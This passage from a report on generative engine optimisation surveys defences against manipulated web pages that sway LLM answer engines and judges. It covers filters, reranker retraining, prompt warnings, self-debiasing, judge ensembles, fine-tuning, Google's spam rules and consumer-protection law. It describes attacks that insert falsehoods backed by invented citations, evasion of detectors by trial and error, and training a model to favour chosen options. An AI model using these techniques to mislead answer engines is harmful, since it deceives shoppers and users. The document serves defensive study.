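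*Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) tested whether existing safety filters stop optimised pages that contain a false claim. For each of 247 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote one of five web pages in two ways. One version improved the structure and phrasing but kept the facts. The other also inserted a chosen falsehood, supported by invented authorities and citations. Three open models answered the questions from the pages. An answer scored 1 if it asserted the falsehood outright, 0.5 if it hedged or also gave the truth, and 0 if it was correct.

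| Filter | What it looks for in the retrieved text | Average attack score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.7% |
| Granite Guardian | Harmful content | 54.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe content | 52.5% |
| C-GEO Guard | Similarity to known distorting rewrites | 29.2% |

The two general filters caught almost nothing because they look for toxic or dangerous text, and a false statement about a lamp is neither. A fourth defence had the answering model check whether the retrieved pages supported its draft. This check can't catch a falsehood that came from one of those pages. With one model, it blocked 3.2% of answers based on distorted pages and 4.9% of answers based on clean pages. With another, it blocked 98.4% of answers based on clean pages.

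C-GEO Guard, which Zheng and colleagues trained for the purpose, is small enough to run cheaply on every passage. It converts a passage into a vector e and compares it with the average vector c of each known type of distortion:

score(e) = max over types k of (e · c_k)

The guard blocks a passage if its score reaches a threshold. Answer quality barely changed, at 4.48 out of 5 with the guard and 4.49 without it. The guard also worked on rewrites by GPT-5.5, cutting the attack score by 60%.

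However, the guard was trained on rewrites produced by much the same process as the test pages, and it recognises patterns of wording without checking facts. It might therefore miss a plainly written lie, or block an honest page that quotes experts in a style similar to the rewrites.

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, try to demote optimised pages even when everything in them is true. Their system, GEO Defender, retrains a reranker on sets of three pages: an original, an optimised rewrite of it, and another ordinary page on the same subject. Training compares each page's share of the ranking probability before and after:

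r(page) = ln(share after training / share before training)

If the rewrite's share falls from 40% to 10%, r is −1.39. If the original's share rises from 20% to 30%, r is +0.41. Training widens the gap between these two values and also pushes r for the other ordinary page above r for the rewrite. To keep the two ordinary pages in the same order relative to each other, it also penalises any difference in r between them. In a second stage, the answering model receives written advice on which sources to trust, based on earlier successes and failures.

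Across seven rewriting methods and five answering models, the attacks' average success rate fell from 50.3% to 6.2%, and the answers still used 94.1% of the benign evidence. But the benign pages used in training were ones nobody had optimised. Suppose a lamp maker adds verified prices and clearer headings to a buying guide. The new version could pass all four of Martinez's tests, yet it resembles the pages that the reranker learns to place below their originals. The 94.1% figure is therefore probably a poor guide to how such publishers would fare.

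The trial-and-error methods that find wording a ranker places higher could also find wording that either detector fails to flag, if the writer can see the detector's results.

### Warning the model about the cue

The easiest defence during ranking is to add a sentence or two to the prompt. Tang and colleagues told GPT-4o to guard against potential biases and prioritise the quality of the options, then repeated the BiasRecBench tests, in which a weaker option carries a misleading cue. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy GPT-4o lost because of each cue.

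| Task and cue | Loss without a warning | Loss with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, authority | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Papers, popularity | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Shopping, authority | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Shopping, sales claims | 19.5 | 8.5 |
| Hiring, authority | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| Hiring, famous university or employer | 10.0 | 1.0 |

The warning helped in every case, though sales claims still cost GPT-4o 8.5 points. The researchers tested it on no other model.

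Yin and colleagues compared a warning with two other defences. In "self-debiasing", the judge gives a verdict, examines it for a named bias and reconsiders. In the other, a separate model trained to detect bias critiques the verdict instead. The table shows how often the strongest and weakest of their three judges chose the correct answer.

| Cue on the wrong answer | Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing | Trained critic |
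|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| Fabricated citations | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |
| Majority opinion | Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.4% | 96.8% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Majority opinion | Gemma 4 26B | 90.2% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 92.6% |
| Greater length | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Greater length | Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% | 89.4% |
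| Professional formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Professional formatting | Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 88.6% |

Self-debiasing improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. It was weaker against fabricated citations, where it corrected 28 of Claude's 106 errors, compared with 62 for the warning. The critique typically labelled the citation fake and the claim false, but still classed the original verdict as unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. A warning makes the judge discount the citation before it reaches a verdict.

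Self-debiasing also requires extra passes through the model, and it works better when the operator knows which bias to look for. When Claude looked for "any systematic bias" rather than a specific one, its accuracy rose by 2 points instead of 5.6 against fabricated citations, and by 0.8 instead of 4.6 against greater length. Yin and colleagues describe the general version as nearly as effective, which is true of most of the biases they tested but not of these two.

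Both experiments share a more serious limitation. BiasRecBench attaches the cue only to weaker options, and the citation test attaches fabricated citations only to wrong answers, so a model that rejected anything with an award or a citation would score very well. The results don't show whether a model has learned to ignore the cue or to penalise it, and penalising it would harm a seller whose award is real. A better test would put the cue on the better option half the time. Until someone runs that test, it is safer to tell a model to give no weight to unverified awards than to warn it against awards in general.

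### Rubrics, reasoning and both orders

Soumik's April 2026 comparison tested whether common remedies bring judges' verdicts closer to those of people, using 400 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark with human votes. The combined strategy adds step-by-step reasoning and a five-criterion rubric to the swap test. The table gives each judge's agreement with people.

| Judge | Basic prompt | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | Both orders | Combined |
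|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 58.8% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 66.5% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% |

Five of the 20 changes were statistically significant before correction, but with 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Soumik therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. Three gains survived: the combined strategy for Claude and Gemini Flash, and step-by-step reasoning for Claude. Two passages in the paper give the number as two, but the third p-value, 0.0009, is below its threshold of 0.0028. Explicit criteria alone, a common recommendation,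 produced no significant gain for any judge.

The combined strategy doubles the number of calls, but it still cost only about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini Flash, against $0.015 with Claude. However, it isn't a safe default, because it lowered accuracy on LLMBar's deliberately misleading pairs from 66.5% to 53.5% for Llama and from 73.4% to 65.3% for GPT-4o. Step-by-step reasoning worked better on those pairs, raising Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%.

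Closer agreement with people also does not mean less bias. The combined strategy improved Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, the largest gain on MT-Bench, but slightly strengthened its preference for markdown. No strategy reduced verbosity bias in all the judges. Even under the combined strategy, an applicant who writes concisely could lose to one who pads their text, and a writer who knows the five criteria can address each of them without improving the work.

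### Combining several judges

An operator can also average the scores of several models, which helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's score is

score = true quality + shared bias + individual error

and that every judge adds 0.5 points for padding, with individual errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 25 independent judges reduces the individual error to 0.2, but the padded text still gets its extra 0.5 points. The operator has paid for 25 calls, and the bias is now more likely to decide a close contest.

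In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to remove the errors that judges share. Their method uses the way judges' scores vary together over many items to separate links between particular judges from hidden factors that affect many of them. It then estimates quality from the factor it identifies as quality. Across 12 benchmarks, this reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges' scores.

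One version of the method assumes that quality is the strongest factor the judges share. If they all respond more strongly to length, it could mistake length for quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the method's choice of factor against a small set of items rated by people, which takes extra work but protects concise writers. When the judges' scores are simply averaged, a submitter's best tactic is to exploit preferences the judges share, such as a liking for markdown, which was strong in four of Soumik's five judges.

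### Training on examples where the cue misleads

A developer can also train a model on cases in which the option that seems more impressive is worse. Tang and colleagues trained two 14-billion-parameter models this way on 50 hiring cases and tested them on 150 others. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the training explanations, comparing the applicants on their qualifications and arguing against the misleading cues. The table gives accuracy first without each cue, then with it.

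| Model and cue | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, endorsement | 71.3% → 68.0% | 78.0% → 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, famous background | 78.7% → 82.0% | 83.3% → 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, endorsement | 81.3% → 68.7% | 82.0% → 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, famous background | 79.3% → 76.7% | 82.7% → 82.7% |

The clearest improvement was in DeepSeek's response to endorsements, where the loss fell from 12.7 points to 5.3. Qwen also became more accurate when an applicant had a false endorsement, but mostly because it became better at choosing applicants in general. With 150 cases, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

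Training costs more than a warning and requires access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service. It also may not transfer to new cues. Yin and colleagues trained a critic on four kinds of bias. On three new kinds, it made the judges less accurate in five of nine cases, so a dishonest seller could switch to a cue left out of the training. The training examples also need to include winners with genuine credentials, or the model may learn to treat good references as a bad sign. Tang and colleagues add that someone could deliberately use the same technique to teach a model to favour particular options.

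### Google's rules for AI answers

Google's spam policies cover attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search engine as well as ordinary rankings. PPC Land's *google spam policies now officially cover ai overviews and ai mode* (2026) dates this wording to 15 May 2026 and says it applied existing rules without adding new ones. A site that breaks the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results.

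Several of the policies apply to GEO tactics. They ban hidden text, keyword stuffing and producing many low-value pages mainly to influence rankings. They also ban paying for links that pass on ranking credit, but allow paid links marked as sponsored in their code. They forbid automated queries to Google without permission, including rank checks, so a seller can't legitimately run a trial-and-error optimiser against Google Search.

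Another policy covers articles that an outside company places on an established website mainly to benefit from the site's reputation. The live tests suggest that this tactic works. Google may penalise the pages by hand for searchers outside the European Economic Area, while for those inside it, Google may instead rank that part of the site independently of the rest.

Google (2026) announced a guide to its AI features in May, and much of it tells site owners what they can ignore. It says they don't need to write in a special way for AI, split pages into small pieces or aim for a particular length. Publishing a separate page for every variation of a query in order to manipulate AI answers counts as spam. The guide also discourages "inauthentic mentions" on other websites, but only by saying they are less helpful than they seem.

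In October 2026, Google tightened its advice on AI-written pages and invented experts. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the guidance now calls it "critical" for a person to check AI-generated content for accuracy before publication. The *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) lists a new warning against deceptive information about authors. Google's guidelines for the people who rate its search results, as quoted in Search Engine Journal, give made-up author profiles and false medical credentials as examples of deception.

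Google's enforcement of these rules is harder to judge. In Search Engine Journal's *Prediction*, search consultant Lily Ray counts four spam updates in 2026, compared with one in 2025. According to Rijo, she also examined 100 searches for business software. When Google's AI answers cited a page on which a brand ranked itself first, they left that brand out of their recommendations 83% of the time. This doesn't prove that such lists backfire, since most brands are missing from most answers anyway, and Ray sells help to sites that Google has penalised. Schwartz (2026) reports in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* that Google's John Mueller advised against using such lists to rank in AI search because Google's systems will eventually catch them, which implies that some still work.

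Other assistants rely partly on sellers' honesty, as OpenAI does with the reviews and ratings that merchants supply.

### Consumer-protection law

A company can break Google's rules without breaking the law, and vice versa. The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials has been in force since October 2024. It bans businesses from writing or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, and from buying reviews they should know are fake. CORE's invented customer reviews would fall under this ban if a seller published them.

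The same rule forbids a business from passing off a website it controls as an independent source of reviews of products like its own, a practice that closely matches the covert "best of" list. Businesses that knowingly break the rule face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The Commission's separate endorsement guides call for disclosure when a reviewer was paid or has another connection to the seller that readers wouldn't expect.

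The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, including commissioning false consumer reviews, displaying a quality mark without authorisation, and paying for editorial content to promote a product without clearly disclosing the payment. A service that answers consumers' searches must also disclose when payment has raised a product's ranking.

China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law bans false or misleading claims about a product's sales, user reviews and awards. China's 2023 rules on internet advertising require an advertising label on paid search rankings. Both could apply to companies that sell GEO services, depending on what they publish and for whom.

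These laws protect people, not models. A seller can't excuse a fake review on a public page by saying it was written for an AI, because shoppers can read it and be misled. It is less clear how the laws apply to text that only a shopping agent sees, although a shopper who buys a worse lamp because of that text is still harmed by the deception.

The table applies the rules to a lamp seller. The last column is a general guide, since the outcome can depend on the exact wording and the country.

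| Tactic | Google Search | US and EU consumer law |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer headings, plain wording and true specifications | Allowed | Lawful |
| A longer description that repeats the same facts | No ideal length, but keyword stuffing is spam | Lawful |
| Quoting a real award or an accurate sales figure | Allowed | Lawful if not misleading |
| Ranking its own lamp first on its own website | Risky if meant to manipulate answers | Lawful if the ownership is clear and the comparison is fair |
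| Publishing that list on a blog that appears independent | Risky, especially with an invented author | Generally unlawful |
| Paying for an undisclosed recommendation | Spam if it includes a link that passes on ranking credit | Generally unlawful |
| Producing hundreds of near-identical pages | Spam if meant to influence rankings or AI answers | Not unlawful in itself |
| Inventing a review, an award or a sales figure | Risky as deceptive content | Unlawful |

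Sellers can therefore still use most pure presentation effects. The law doesn't stop a seller from choosing a layout, length or confident tone that makes a model more likely to favour its product, as long as the claims are true. A shop may also search for a profitable input order, but it risks misleading customers if it advertises the result as an independent model's choice.
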